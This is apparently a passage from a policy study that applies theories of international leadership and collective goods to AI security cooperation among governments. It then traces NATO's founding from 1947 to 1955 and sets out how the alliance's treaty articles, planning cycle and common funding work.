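The euro crisis complicates the theory further. In June 2012, when government debts threatened the euro, Eichengreen and DeLong feared that Europe was repeating 1931 because it lacked a hegemon. Germany was the obvious stabiliser but did not see the task as its own. Six weeks later Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and the panic in the bond markets eased. The stabiliser turned out to be the central bank, which governments had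 given authority over their money years before. Kindleberger had thought international institutions with real authority were the most attractive solution, though perhaps the least likely.

### Leaders who persuade

The political scientist Oran Young distinguished three kinds of leader in a 1991 article on how states form international institutions. A structural leader turns power into bargaining leverage. An entrepreneurial leader uses negotiating skill to frame the issues and find terms everyone can accept. An intellectual leader changes how the negotiators understand the problem.

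The entrepreneurial leader is a broker. The structural leader overlaps with the provider, but a state with structural power can also use it to make others pay. The dark street example has no intellectual leader, because Bob and Sally already knew what a light was worth to them.

Governments don't know what a pause in a dangerous AI project would be worth. Those that think disaster unlikely see nothing to bargain over, and a provider's money or a broker's skill won't make them want restraint for its own sake, though evidence about the danger might. Bengio was attempting intellectual leadership when he told the Security Council that the race threatens every nation. An intellectual leader needs credibility, and a government or company that would profit from its own warning has less of it.

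### Small groups and coercive leaders

In *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), Duncan Snidal argued that the world doesn't need one dominant state, because several states with substantial stakes can do a leader's work together. Suppose that two middle-sized states, gaining 35 each, replace the leading state in the example. Neither would contribute the full 60 alone, but each could contribute 30 and come out 5 ahead. Cooperation may therefore survive when a dominant power declines, and states that used to free-ride may start to contribute.

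One reply, based on Olson's theory, is that the two middle-sized states form an intermediate group. Each would like the other to pay more, so they may fail to agree even though agreement would benefit both, and a broker could still bring them to agreement. Snidal's argument is still encouraging for AI security, because it means that a few capable governments could pay for a shared defence even if the United States lost interest, provided that their combined gain exceeded the cost.

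Snidal also questioned whether a strong leader benefits its followers. A state powerful enough to supply the defence may also be powerful enough to make others pay for it. The leading state gains 70 from the defence. If it forces each of the nine small states to pay 4, it pays 24 itself, and each small state is still 1 better off than with no defence. If it forces each of them to pay 6, it pays only 6 and ends up with 64, while each small state is 1 worse off than with no defence. The ten states have the same defence in both cases, so a working institution is not enough to show that its leader has treated the others well.

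States outside the group may fare even worse. Olson notes that military spending that is a public good for one country can be a "public bad" for another, and can harm the world as a whole. A government might put the interests of its AI alliance above its own and benefit every member, yet fail to serve the world's interest because it frightens a rival into racing faster.

Critics of hegemonic stability theory concluded that an open world economy does not need a hegemon and may suffer from one. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replies that these critics overstate their case. One of their objections was that free trade may not be a public good, since a country can open its market to some countries and close it to others. The same objection applies to access to AI models, but not to safety from stolen models.

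### Whether cooperation outlives the leader

Robert Keohane accepted in *After Hegemony* (1984) that a dominant state makes it easier to found institutions, but he argued that cooperation can continue after its power declines. Institutions help each state find out what the others are doing. They also make new agreements easier to reach and discourage states from breaking promises, because the same states will have to deal with one another again. Institutions are also easier to maintain than to create. Olson similarly observes that a group organised for one purpose has already done the work of organising for another.

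In the earlier example, the leading state gains 50. If it also pays a one-time cost of 6 to set up the arrangement, it has a net loss of 4 in the first year and a net gain of 2 in every later year, so it is ahead overall from the fourth year on. Paying the setup cost is therefore in its own interest if it is patient enough to wait. Once that cost is paid, all four payers have a reason to keep the arrangement going.

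Repeated dealings can even solve a prisoner's dilemma. In the race described earlier, each side got 5 if both held back, 2 if both raced, and 8 if it raced alone. Suppose the two sides meet repeatedly, and each will race forever once the other has raced. A side that races first gains an extra 3 in that round but loses 3 in every later round. Holding back is therefore rational as long as the chance of another round is always at least 50%. The two sides need reliable information about each other's conduct, which an institution can supply, but they don't need anyone to fine them.

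All this assumes that the states will deal with each other again. If the first state to build superintelligence could stop its rival from ever catching up, one betrayal would decide the race permanently, and no threat of later retaliation would deter it. Keohane wrote mainly about economic relations among rich market economies, which had more interests in common than the United States and China do. His argument fits cooperation among America's allies, or routine exchanges such as incident reports, much better than it fits the race to superintelligence.

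### Communities that govern themselves

Ostrom reports that Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis", and her *Governing the Commons* presents cases that contradict it. One is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. They listed the spots, drew lots for them every September, and then moved along by one spot each day so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. They did not need to hire guards, because a fisher who found someone else in his place would object at once. The scheme served every fisher's own interest, and no single fisher had to dominate the rest.

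Ostrom found that in lasting arrangements, users tended to know who was entitled to the resource, help write the rules, and be able to watch one another with little effort. They also tended to punish a first offence lightly and repeated offences more heavily.

AI developers meet few of these conditions. Anyone can download an open model, so nobody can draw up a complete list of users. A training run inside a data centre is much harder to spot than a boat in the wrong place. Light punishment for a first offence does little good if that offence is a catastrophe. An arrangement for developers to warn one another about security holes has better prospects, because the developers involved are few, they deal with each other regularly, and a late warning often comes to light eventually.

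### A network in place of a leader

Some people doubt that AI needs a central body. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that no single government or organisation can keep up with AI, and that the present set of overlapping forums suits it best. Other forums can carry on if one stalls, and governments can see which approach works when two forums attempt the same task. The internet has no central governing body either. ICANN, the nonprofit corporation that manages its domain names, no longer has any connection with the American government and answers to a range of interested groups.

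The paper traces how ideas have spread from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. In 2016 Japan proposed that the G7 study AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a larger group of mostly rich countries, took on the project and in 2019 adopted ethical principles that spread to 44 countries. Japan held the G7 presidency again in 2023 and launched talks that produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Another 49 governments have joined a group that supports the code, and the OECD has designed a way for companies to report how they apply it.

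This history is evidence that a network does not need one permanent leader, but not that it can do without leadership. Japan acted as broker both times. The presidency rotates, so other countries can take a turn, and none of them has to be the strongest power in AI.

A network has an advantage where a single best effort protects everyone, because only one of many attempts has to succeed. If a dozen institutes all try to devise tests for dangerous models, the duplication is useful. Where security depends on the weakest link, ten forums achieve nothing if the careless party joins none of them, or joins and then ignores a voluntary code. Kerry and colleagues accept that any broad agreement on military AI depends on the United States and China. They also acknowledge that the internet has needed security added later, and with a dangerous model that might be too late.

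The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also favours several overlapping institutions, partly because different tasks need different members and partly because treaties take so long. But it acknowledges that the institutions may leave gaps or work against each other if no one coordinates them, and that a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another or set up a rival. The paper recommends that countries negotiate shared principles from the outset. Here too, a broker would have to bring them together.

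### Which problems need which leader

The objections weaken the second premise but do not refute it. Some groups can manage without a leader, and several states can sometimes share the role. But a broker is useful in almost every case, and a provider is necessary when the other states' combined gain would be less than the cost. The table shows which kind of leadership is most likely to help with each AI security problem.

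| AI security problem | Most useful leadership | What the leader must be willing to do |
|---|---|---|
| Devising tests and repairing shared software | Provider, or a broker if no state gains enough to pay alone | Pay for what benefits it |
| Incident reporting | Broker to agree deadlines, and national authorities to enforce them | Share its own bad news in return for others' |
| A poorly guarded model abroad | Provider who helps to pay for better security and can offer access to its own models in return | Spend money on another country's safety to reduce its own risk |
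| Biological misuse, and release of untested models | National authorities, with a broker to align their rules and a provider to help poorer countries | Restrict its own developers as well as foreign ones |
| A race in which each side would stop if the other did | Broker who arranges inspections | Accept inspection itself |
| A race in which each side would still gain by cheating | Authority, unless repeated dealings and inspection can deter cheating | Accept orders or penalties that it cannot veto |
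| A race in which governments see little danger | Intellectual leader | Publish evidence, even if it damages its own industry |

Most of these tasks require a leader to take a long view of its own interest, and none requires a net loss if the parties can agree on how to share the cost. A government might still refuse, because the costs come first and fall on influential industries, while much of the benefit is the absence of a disaster.

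A race is much harder to solve if each side would still gain by cheating and one betrayal could be decisive. Solving it would require an authority over the most powerful states, and those states would have to create it. For the other problems, NATO would be a useful precedent if the United States paid early for security it expected to enjoy later, even if it never acted against its own interest.

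## How NATO was founded, 1947–1955

Britain started the negotiations that led to NATO, although the United States became the alliance's strongest member. Britain could no longer defend or supply Western Europe by itself, so it acted as a broker, looking for a country to provide a defence that neither it nor its neighbours could afford.

### From a pact against Germany to an appeal to Washington

On 4 March 1947 Britain and France signed the Treaty of Dunkirk, promising to help each other if Germany attacked again. In January 1948 the British Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, joined the French in offering similar treaties to Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

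Bevin did not think such treaties would hold in a crisis without American backing. On 27 January his ambassador in Washington, Lord Inverchapel, wrote to Robert Lovett, the second-ranking official at the State Department, that Western Europe could not yet "stand on its own feet" (*The British Ambassador (Inverchapel) to the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948). Britain could meet only a small part of its neighbours' economic needs, and it expected to have to admit sooner or later that it could not say what its own forces would do on the Continent. Bevin realised that the Americans might find it hard to commit troops to Europe, but he hoped they would at least join Britain in a general promise to go to war with an aggressor, so that threatened countries would not give in.

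Four weeks later, Communists seized power in Prague. The Soviet Union then pressed Finland into a treaty, and Norway feared it would be next. On 11 March Bevin proposed an Atlantic pact, and the American Secretary of State, George Marshall, agreed to talks the next day. On 17 March Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Treaty of Brussels, which obliged them to give any member attacked in Europe all the military and other aid in their power. Europeans wanted the same kind of promise from the United States.

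### Eleven days in the Pentagon

American, British and Canadian officials met secretly at the Pentagon six times between 22 March and 1 April 1948. The Americans excluded the French because they considered them a security risk. But Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who worked on the talks, was reporting on them to Moscow, so the Soviet government knew more about the plan than the French did.

The officials considered several forms of American commitment. A presidential declaration would be quick, but it would not bind later presidents or Congresses. If the United States joined the Brussels Treaty, Canada would have no clear role, and the Americans hoped that treaty would grow into a European federation. A pact open to every free nation would take too long. They settled on a North Atlantic treaty, partly because the geographical limit gave them a reason to leave out Latin America and Australia,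 which they thought faced no direct Soviet threat.

The Canadians wanted to go further, and their draft included a board that would decide how members should respond to an attack. This board would have been the closest thing to an authority over the allies, but the agreed paper omitted it. An American draft let each government decide for itself whether an attack had taken place. Lester Pearson, the head of Canada's foreign ministry, objected that this wording would discourage countries from signing and encourage the aggressor they hoped to deter, and the Americans softened it.

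Canada also had its own reasons. Its prime minister, Mackenzie King, was pleased that the plan gave the United States more of the duty of keeping peace in the Atlantic. Hume Wrong, the Canadian ambassador in Washington, expected an alliance to calm Canadian fears about American forces on Canadian soil, because the defence of North America would become a small part of a larger plan.

The officials wrote up the result as a purely American proposal. This avoided offending the French and concealed from Congress that the Truman administration had already worked out a plan with two foreign governments. The United States did not publish the records until 1974.

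### Asking the Senate first

The United States needs the approval of two-thirds of its Senate to ratify a treaty. In 1948 the Republicans controlled the Senate, and President Harry Truman, a Democrat, faced an election in November. His administration therefore worked with Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, on a resolution setting out in advance what kind of pact the Senate might accept. The Senate passed the Vandenberg Resolution by 64 votes to 4 on 11 June.

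The resolution set two conditions for American membership of any pact. Members had to practise "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid", a precaution against free-riding, and the pact had to involve the national security of the United States. The second condition meant that the Senate had ruled out a purely altruistic alliance, at least on paper, before formal negotiations began.

Later in June the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to the western sectors of Berlin, and American and British aircraft began to supply the city. On 6 July the Washington talks widened to include France, Belgium and the Netherlands. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the First Meeting of the Washington Exploratory Talks on Security* (1948), Lovett told the ambassadors that the United States did not contemplate any kind of guarantee. Quoting the Senate, he said America could not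 afford "to re-build a fire trap". He also asked for absolute secrecy, because a leak during the election campaign might wreck the enterprise, but Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who was spying for the Soviet Union, was at the meeting.

The Berlin crisis made the threat more vivid, but the Americans still would not turn the talks into formal negotiations until after the November elections.

### "Such action as it deems necessary"

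The hardest argument was over Article 5, the promise of mutual defence. The United States had entered both world wars years after they began, and Europeans wanted a promise that would bring it in at once. But under the American constitution, only Congress can declare war. A treaty that obliged the United States to fight whenever an ally was attacked would have taken that decision away from Congress.

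In early 1949 the draft committed each ally to take "forthwith" whatever "military or other" action "as may be necessary". Dean Acheson, the new Secretary of State, showed it to Vandenberg and his successor as committee chairman, the Texas Democrat Tom Connally. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) for 5 February records that Vandenberg wanted "forthwith", "military" and "as may be necessary" removed. He also thought a second version left it unclear who would decide what was "necessary". Connally said the United States was giving so much that it should insist on safeguards for Congress's power to declare war. Acheson's adviser Charles Bohlen conceded that America was "in one sense" giving more than it would receive, but said the pact would work only if every member joined willingly.

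By 14 February the subject had come up on the Senate floor, and both senators had hardened their positions. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) for that day records them insisting that the treaty create no obligation to go to war, "moral or otherwise". Connally even questioned whether it should treat an attack on one ally as an attack on all. Three days later, Acheson noted in his *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* (1949) that Truman wanted the words "including the use of armed force" and would accept a weaker draft only "after a stout fight". Truman planned to invite Connally over that evening to make clear that Acheson spoke for the president.

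| Point in dispute | What the senators wanted | Signed treaty |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on one is an attack on all | Connally preferred "a threat to the peace of all"; Vandenberg would keep it | Kept |
| Help must come "forthwith" | Vandenberg wanted the word removed | Kept |
| Help may be "military" | Both wanted the word removed | "Including the use of armed force" |
| Who decides what help is necessary | Connally proposed adding "as it may deem necessary" | "Such action as it deems necessary" |

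The Europeans kept most of the strong language, but the Senate won the right for each ally to choose how to meet its obligation to help, which mattered most to it and still holds today. Article 11 adds that members will carry out the treaty in accordance with their own constitutional processes. Congress therefore kept its freedom, but this left some uncertainty in Europe about how the United States would respond to an attack. More American soldiers stationed in the path of an attack would have reduced that uncertainty, because an attacker would have had to fight them from the start, but in 1949 the United States was not offering to send more.

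### What each government wanted

Acheson gave the senators two reasons for the pact. It would deter a future aggressor, and it would help settle the problem of Germany. France would be unlikely to accept less allied control over Germany, or fewer occupation troops there, unless it felt safe from both Germany and the Soviet Union. Connally had understood that a main American gain would be the use of bases in Greenland and Iceland. Without those, he said, the United States "would not be getting very much".

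France wanted the treaty to cover Algeria, which it then ruled. A State Department record of a conversation with the French ambassador in February 1949 shows that France also hoped for a body of American, British and French military chiefs in Washington. Italy has no Atlantic coast, but its supporters used the concession on Algeria to argue for its membership. The State Department's *Minutes of the Fifteenth Meeting of the Washington Exploratory Talks on Security* (1949) record the Dutch ambassador's view that Algeria's inclusion had strengthened Italy's case. Portugal was a dictatorship, but the British cared more about its islands in the Azores.

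Twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty on 4 April 1949. Truman compared them to householders on the same street who form an association for their protection. Each country also had several things it wanted from the others.

During the Senate hearings that spring, a senator asked Acheson whether the United States would have to send substantial numbers of troops to Europe as a more or less permanent contribution. Acheson answered with "a clear and absolute 'no'". But *Time* reported his view that senators who approved the treaty could not consistently refuse to arm Western Europe, though they could decide how much to send. He said American arms would be only a sixth or a seventh of what the treaty nations provided for themselves. The French ambassador told Acheson that the arms programme would help his foreign minister in the parliamentary debate on the treaty, according to the State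 Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) for 8 July.

The Senate approved the treaty on 21 July by 82 votes to 13. It was the first peacetime military alliance the United States had entered outside the Western Hemisphere since the eighteenth century.

### The organisation came later

The treaty set up a council and left it to work out nearly everything else. While diplomats were still drafting the treaty, the State Department's Hickerson, who dealt with European affairs, complained that planning for the organisation could not go far until the American military chiefs said what they wanted, "as distinct from what they do not want". The North Atlantic Council's *Final Communiqué* (1949) reports that the council, at its first meeting on 17 September, created a defence committee, a military committee with a standing group, and five regional planning groups. The standing group, made up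 of the United States, Britain and France, resembled the body the French had asked for. NATO still had no supreme commander or forces under common command.

That changed after North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. Western governments feared that the Soviet Union might attempt something similar in Europe, where Germany was also divided. Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, proposed talks with the Americans about what Moscow might do next, and the State Department's *Consultation on problems relating to the outbreak of the Korean conflict* records that Truman agreed on 8 July. In September the allies decided to create an integrated force under a single command. In December they chose General Dwight Eisenhower, who had led the Allied invasion of France in 1944, as its first Supreme Commander.

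Truman decided to send four more American divisions to join the two already in Germany, less than two years after Acheson had ruled out such a contribution with an "absolute no". Truman claimed the power to do this without asking Congress, and the Senate debated it for three months. In April 1951 the Senate approved the four divisions and resolved that he should seek Congress's consent before sending any more.

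This sequence qualifies the claim that leaders foresaw a need and built a lasting institution to meet it. In 1949 the Truman administration promised its allies some weapons and help if they were attacked, but left itself free to choose what form that help would take. It accepted the more expensive commitments only after the Korean War had frightened the governments involved. But the treaty made those later steps much easier. The allies already had a council, planning groups and a legal commitment to one another, so they could strengthen an existing pact instead of negotiating a new one. This fits the argument that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, though a crisis may be needed to give a new institution any strength.

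### The Lisbon goals and the European army

In February 1952 NATO's council met in Lisbon and set targets of 50 divisions by the end of that year and 96 by the end of 1954, counting reserves. The allies also agreed to appoint a Secretary General and to keep permanent representatives at a headquarters in Paris. They carried out these administrative reforms but never came close to 96 divisions. In 1953 NATO had about 25 divisions ready for battle, some 15 in Central Europe and 10 in Italy and Scandinavia. The allies reduced the goal to about 35 and relied more on American nuclear weapons.

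European governments had good reasons to fall short, since they were still rebuilding their economies and rearmament was driving up prices. The American nuclear arsenal also made it easier for them to stop adding troops. If American bombs would deter an invasion anyway, Belgium would be spending a great deal on another division that added little to its safety.

West Germany was the obvious source of more soldiers, but the rest of Western Europe had defeated Germany only a few years earlier. On 1 December 1949, Acheson told the French ambassador that the United States had consistently denied rumours of German rearmament, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949). In September 1950, during the Korean War, he proposed rearmament himself and linked it to the offer of more American troops.

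The French government could not accept a German army and did not want to lose the American divisions. On 24 October 1950 its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed that German soldiers serve in small units within a single European army. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty for such a European Defence Community in May 1952. It would have placed their forces in Europe under shared institutions with far more independent power than any in NATO.

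The United States pressed hard for the plan. In December 1953 President Eisenhower's Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, warned of an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if it failed. France had proposed the plan, but its National Assembly rejected it on 30 August 1954, by 319 votes to 264. Many deputies were as unwilling to dissolve the French army as they were to see a German one. The plan was the only one in these years that would have put a real military authority above governments.

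Britain again acted as broker. Its Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, arranged for West Germany to have its own army under NATO command and to promise not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. To reassure the French, Britain pledged to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the Continent, which Bevin had been unable to promise in January 1948. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955, and the Soviet Union founded the Warsaw Pact with its Eastern European allies the same month.

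### Why the founders did it

People who cite NATO as proof of leadership above national interest often picture statesmen who overrode public opinion for the common good, and parts of the record fit that description. American officials planned an alliance in secret with two foreign governments and passed the result off as their own work. Truman fought for the words "armed force" against senators whose votes he needed.

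NATO's founders were ahead of domestic opinion, but instead of overriding it they spent about eighteen months bargaining for consent. The administration asked the Senate for guidance before it negotiated, waited for an election, and let two senators rewrite the treaty's central clause, accepting Connally's formula. Senate majorities of 64 to 4 and 82 to 13 suggest that little opposition remained by the time senators voted. Truman came closest to defying Congress when he sent the four divisions, and even then the Senate ended up approving them.

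Another explanation is that states joined forces against a common threat, the Soviet Union, which had become too powerful for them to face separately. This explains much of the timing, since the Pentagon talks followed the coup in Prague and Soviet pressure on Norway, and the integrated command followed the invasion of South Korea. It also explains why countries as different as Norway and Portugal signed the same treaty.

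Balancing explains other facts less well. Bevin approached Washington before the Prague coup. He already wanted to resist Communism, but the treaties he was then offering his neighbours were aimed mainly at Germany. Sweden stayed out of the alliance, although it was much closer to the Soviet Union than Portugal, which joined. American officials did not always share their allies' alarm. In July 1948 Bohlen told the working group that its draft perhaps overstated Russia's strength, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Fourth Meeting of the Working Group* (1948). A threat alone also does not determine the form of the response. The Americans could have stopped at a presidential declaration or a shipment of arms, and several of them would have preferred something looser than the treaty they signed. Foot (1984), in *The American Origins of NATO*, concludes that the perception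 of a Soviet challenge was necessary for American membership but does not adequately explain it.

The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad argues in *Empire by Invitation* (1986) that American influence grew even more strikingly than Soviet influence in the first years after the war, and that it grew in Western Europe largely because governments there asked for it. Bevin's letter of January 1948 is an explicit invitation. Throughout the Pentagon talks, the British and Canadians pressed for a binding treaty instead of a declaration, and France complained mostly that American help was too little and too late. This reading explains why the Americans made a firmer commitment than they had first planned. It also helps explain why the alliance held together, since members had joined by choice and could bargain over the terms.

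In 1948 Bevin also wrote memos about Western Europe as a "Third Force". These could suggest that he wanted independence from Washington more than American leadership, but Dissent's *Ernest Bevin's Third Force Memos* argues that he never saw a Third Force as an alternative to choosing sides.

A more serious objection is that the invitations came from governments whose citizens were divided. In April 1948 about 31% of Italian voters chose an alliance of Communists and left-wing Socialists, and the American government secretly funded the parties opposed to it. The United States had therefore helped choose some of the governments that invited it. It also pushed to rearm Germany without an invitation from France, pressing its own plan on that reluctant ally for four years. It eventually got a German army, though not through the European force it had backed.

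The invitation also does not explain why the United States accepted it. Lovett, Acheson and the senators gave reasons of national interest, namely deterrence, a settlement in Germany and bases in the North Atlantic. The best evidence that the United States made a sacrifice is Bohlen's remark that it was giving more than it would receive. But he was answering a senator who wanted more safeguards, and he qualified the remark with "in one sense". Nobody in the meetings two weeks earlier or later proposed that the United States accept a net loss for Europe's sake, and the Vandenberg Resolution would not have allowed it. The American founders accepted early burdens for security they expected to share, and they promised as much as they did only because the British and Canadians persuaded them.

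## How NATO turns a promise into shared defence

Three promises in the 1949 treaty, in Articles 3, 4 and 5, still define what each ally owes the others. None of them specifies an amount, a deadline or a penalty. Much of what the allies added later makes up for this vagueness.

### Three promises

Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty (NATO, 1949) commits the allies to develop their "individual and collective capacity to resist armed attack". It carries over the Vandenberg Resolution's precaution against free-riding by making self-defence part of what each ally promises. But it doesn't define how much capacity is enough, so a government that spends little on defence can still claim to comply.

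Under Article 4, the allies must consult whenever any of them believes a member's security is threatened. NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* (2025) lists nine formal requests since 1949, five from Türkiye and none from the United States. Some requests led to help. After Syrian shells killed five Turkish civilians in October 2012, Türkiye asked for Patriot air-defence missiles and the allies agreed to send them. A request takes little effort to make and obliges thirty-one other governments to take a position, so they cannot easily ignore a threat to a small member.

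The same publicity can discourage an ally from requesting consultations. Three Russian cruise missiles came down in Poland on 20 November 2026. According to Defence24's *Russian missiles in Poland. Allies cautious over NATO Article 4*, which relays a Reuters report, some European governments held back from making a formal request because they were unsure how far the United States would support them. They presumably feared that a divided meeting would reveal more to Moscow than no meeting.

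The United States, NATO's leading state, has never been keen to consult before it acts. When Canada proposed a resolution in 1954 urging members to raise more issues in the council, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles accepted it on condition that consultation stayed "within the bounds of common sense". He added that in a sudden emergency, action mattered more than discussion. Two years later, Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal without telling Washington. NATO credits the resulting quarrel with making the allies take consultation seriously.

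The allies have invoked Article 5, the promise of mutual defence, only once, after the terrorist attacks on the United States of 11 September 2001. NATO radar aircraft patrolled American skies for about seven months, which freed American aircraft for use elsewhere. NATO's founders had expected the United States to give help rather than receive it. Article 5 lets each ally choose what help to give, and in this case the United States also chose what help to accept. It took the aircraft but fought the first months of the war in Afghanistan outside NATO's command, with partners it chose itself.

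Article 5 is meant mainly to influence outsiders. An attacker who expects to fight the whole alliance has less to gain, and while nobody attacks, the allies lose much less than they would in a war. The promise deters attackers only if they believe it. In June 2025, President Donald Trump was asked whether the United States would respond to an attack on an ally. He said it depended "on your definition", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO Members Sign Up for More Spending*. At that month's summit he said of Article 5, "I stand with it."

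### What a veto is worth

Because NATO decides by consensus, an ally that cares little about a decision can withhold its agreement until it gets something it cares about more. Sweden applied to join in May 2022 but did not become a member until March 2024, largely because Türkiye and Hungary delayed their approval. Within days of Türkiye's ratification, the American government approved the sale of F-16 fighters that Türkiye had long wanted. In July 2026 Türkiye tried at the last minute to hold up a plan to overhaul NATO's fuel network, then relented, according to E&E News' *NATO seals €27B overhaul of Cold War-era fuel network*.

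The allies have found ways to make a veto more awkward to use. The Atlantic Council describes a "silence procedure" in which officials circulate a proposal that not every ally openly supports and treat it as adopted unless one objects. A government with mild doubts can then let the proposal pass without having to vote for it.

In 2003, Türkiye asked NATO to plan for Türkiye's defence in case the coming war in Iraq spread. The United States backed the request, but France, Germany and Belgium objected that planning would treat the war as inevitable. It helped to move the question to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat because it had left NATO's military structure in 1966. Belgium was soon the only ally still objecting and gave way (Congressional Research Service, 2003), and Türkiye got radar aircraft and Patriot missiles. Every ally has the legal right to veto a decision,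 but using it is politically difficult, especially for a small country acting alone.

### A commander who borrows his forces

NATO's Supreme Allied Commander in Europe has always been an American officer. He draws up the plans for defending the continent, and in a war he would direct the forces that allies placed under him. In peacetime most of those forces answer to their own governments.

An integrated command changes incentives in two ways. When an ally's brigade has a role in a common plan, both the ally and the neighbours who would be exposed if the brigade failed to arrive know what it is meant to do. The command also ties the United States to the outcome, since an American officer would be running the defence from the first day. About 84,000 American troops were in Europe in support of NATO in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

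NATO leaders approved regional defence plans at Vilnius in 2023. *NATO's revival of collective defence and the challenge of national commitments* argues that the system for securing national forces for these plans seems to give the Supreme Commander too much power, and that parliaments should examine it. This is a fair complaint about long-term planning, which happens largely out of public view.

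The Supreme Commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, has less power in a crisis than the complaint suggests. After the missiles fell in Poland, the Polish government asked its allies to send F-35 fighters and reconnaissance equipment. Grynkewich agreed to send one radar surveillance aircraft. HotNews.ro's *În ciuda apelurilor din România și Polonia, aliații NATO ezită să aloce* reports that, according to diplomats who spoke to Politico, the allies had not agreed to any transfers of their own, partly because stocks were short and partly because they didn't want to put national equipment under NATO command. Romania had asked for equipment in October and was still waiting.

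### Targets that a country cannot veto

The defence planning cycle sets out how much each ally should contribute, which Article 3 leaves open. NATO (2025) describes a four-year cycle in which governments first agree what kinds of operation the alliance should be able to carry out. NATO's two strategic commands then work out what forces these operations would require and divide them into a package of "capability targets" for each ally, on the principle of fair shares. Every two years, each government answers a detailed survey about its forces, plans and budgets. NATO's staff assess each ally, including how its plans would affect what the Supreme Commander could do in a war, and the other allies examine the assessment.

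The allies settle these packages by "consensus minus one" rather than ordinary consensus, so a country cannot veto its own target if all the others agree on it. Suppose NATO needs ten air-defence batteries and one ally wants to supply one instead of two. Under ordinary consensus that ally could refuse, but under consensus minus one it has to persuade the governments that would have to supply the missing battery. The review also gives some assurance to allies that would do their share if others did theirs, as in the stag hunt, because each can see what the rest have planned.

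But these targets are not binding. Defence ministers agree to include them in national planning, and NATO stresses that the process does not compromise national sovereignty. A government that falls short faces an uncomfortable meeting and a critical report. In Lisbon in 1952, the allies agreed on a goal of 96 divisions, which they did not meet.

In the latest, more ambitious round, NATO asked for a 30% increase in the targets, and 80% of allies had accepted by March 2025, according to Defense News' *NATO to ask allies for 30% capability boost, top commander says* (2025). Admiral Pierre Vandier, who runs the planning, said that the biggest members had signed on, "even those who didn't usually accept", which implies that some large allies had declined earlier targets despite the rule about vetoes. NATO (2025) announced that ministers had agreed the new targets on 5 June. In *Why NATO's Defence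 Planning Process will transform the Alliance*, Lapsley and Vandier (2025) credit the process with the most consequential change in European and Canadian defence in two generations. Both are NATO officials, though, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 would have driven up defence plans even without a planning cycle.

### Common standards and common money

Allied armies can share ammunition, fuel and radio messages only if their equipment is compatible. NATO therefore publishes technical standards, which governments can choose whether to adopt. The standards need little outside enforcement, because a country that uses a different size of cartridge from most of its neighbours cannot borrow ammunition from them. Each country that adopts a standard therefore gives the remaining countries a stronger reason to follow.

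The hard part is choosing the first standard, and larger allies have more influence over the choice. In the early 1950s the United States insisted on its own 7.62 mm rifle cartridge, although Britain had developed a smaller one. The allies gave in and made the American round standard. In the 1960s the United States switched its own troops to a smaller cartridge anyway, and in 1980 NATO adopted a Belgian version of it.

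Common funding pays for things that serve every ally, such as headquarters, command systems and pipelines. A formula based mainly on national income fixes each country's share, so governments don't have to argue over who pays for each item. If richer countries have more to protect, this is close to Olson's remedy of splitting the cost of an improvement in proportion to the benefit. On 22 July 2026 the allies set a ceiling of €6.5 billion on common funding for 2027, up from a budget of €5.3 billion for 2026 (NATO, 2026). They also approved the €27 billion plan to modernise and extend the fuel network.

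These sums are tiny compared with what the allies spend on forces they each control. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), from an Estonian think tank, puts defence spending in 2026 at about $634 billion for the European allies and Canada and $850 billion for the United States. The 2027 ceiling is therefore about 0.5% of the combined total. The comparison is rough, because the spending figures use 2021 prices and the ceiling doesn't. SIPRI's *NATO's direct funding arrangements* calculated a share of about 0.3% for 2024.

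The American share of NATO's common budgets fell from about 22% in 2019 to about 16% after the United States complained about burden sharing, according to bpb, the German federal agency for civic education. Germany paid the same share once Sweden had joined. The United States accounts for about 57% of the allies' defence spending, though that includes spending on forces meant for Asia. It contributes mainly through its own troops and weapons, which it can move or withdraw without asking NATO.

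### Nuclear weapons in allied hands, but not in allied control

The Dukakis Institute's steward would keep a dangerous technology and decide who else could use it. The United States has had this kind of arrangement for nuclear weapons in Europe since the 1950s, and its allies help operate it.

The first American battlefield nuclear weapons reached Europe in September 1954. From 1957, the United States gave allies without nuclear weapons the means to deliver American ones. It supplied missiles that could carry ordinary or nuclear warheads, and kits that let fighter-bombers carry atomic bombs, according to PIR Center's *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025). It also trained allied soldiers. Agreements with the Netherlands, Italy, West Germany and others kept the warheads in American custody.

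American custody was loose at first. Members of a congressional committee who toured the bases in 1960 found allied aircraft on alert with American bombs already loaded, in one case guarded by a single young American sentry. To supplement promises and guards, President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks in 1962 for the nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a person who seized one could not easily set it off.

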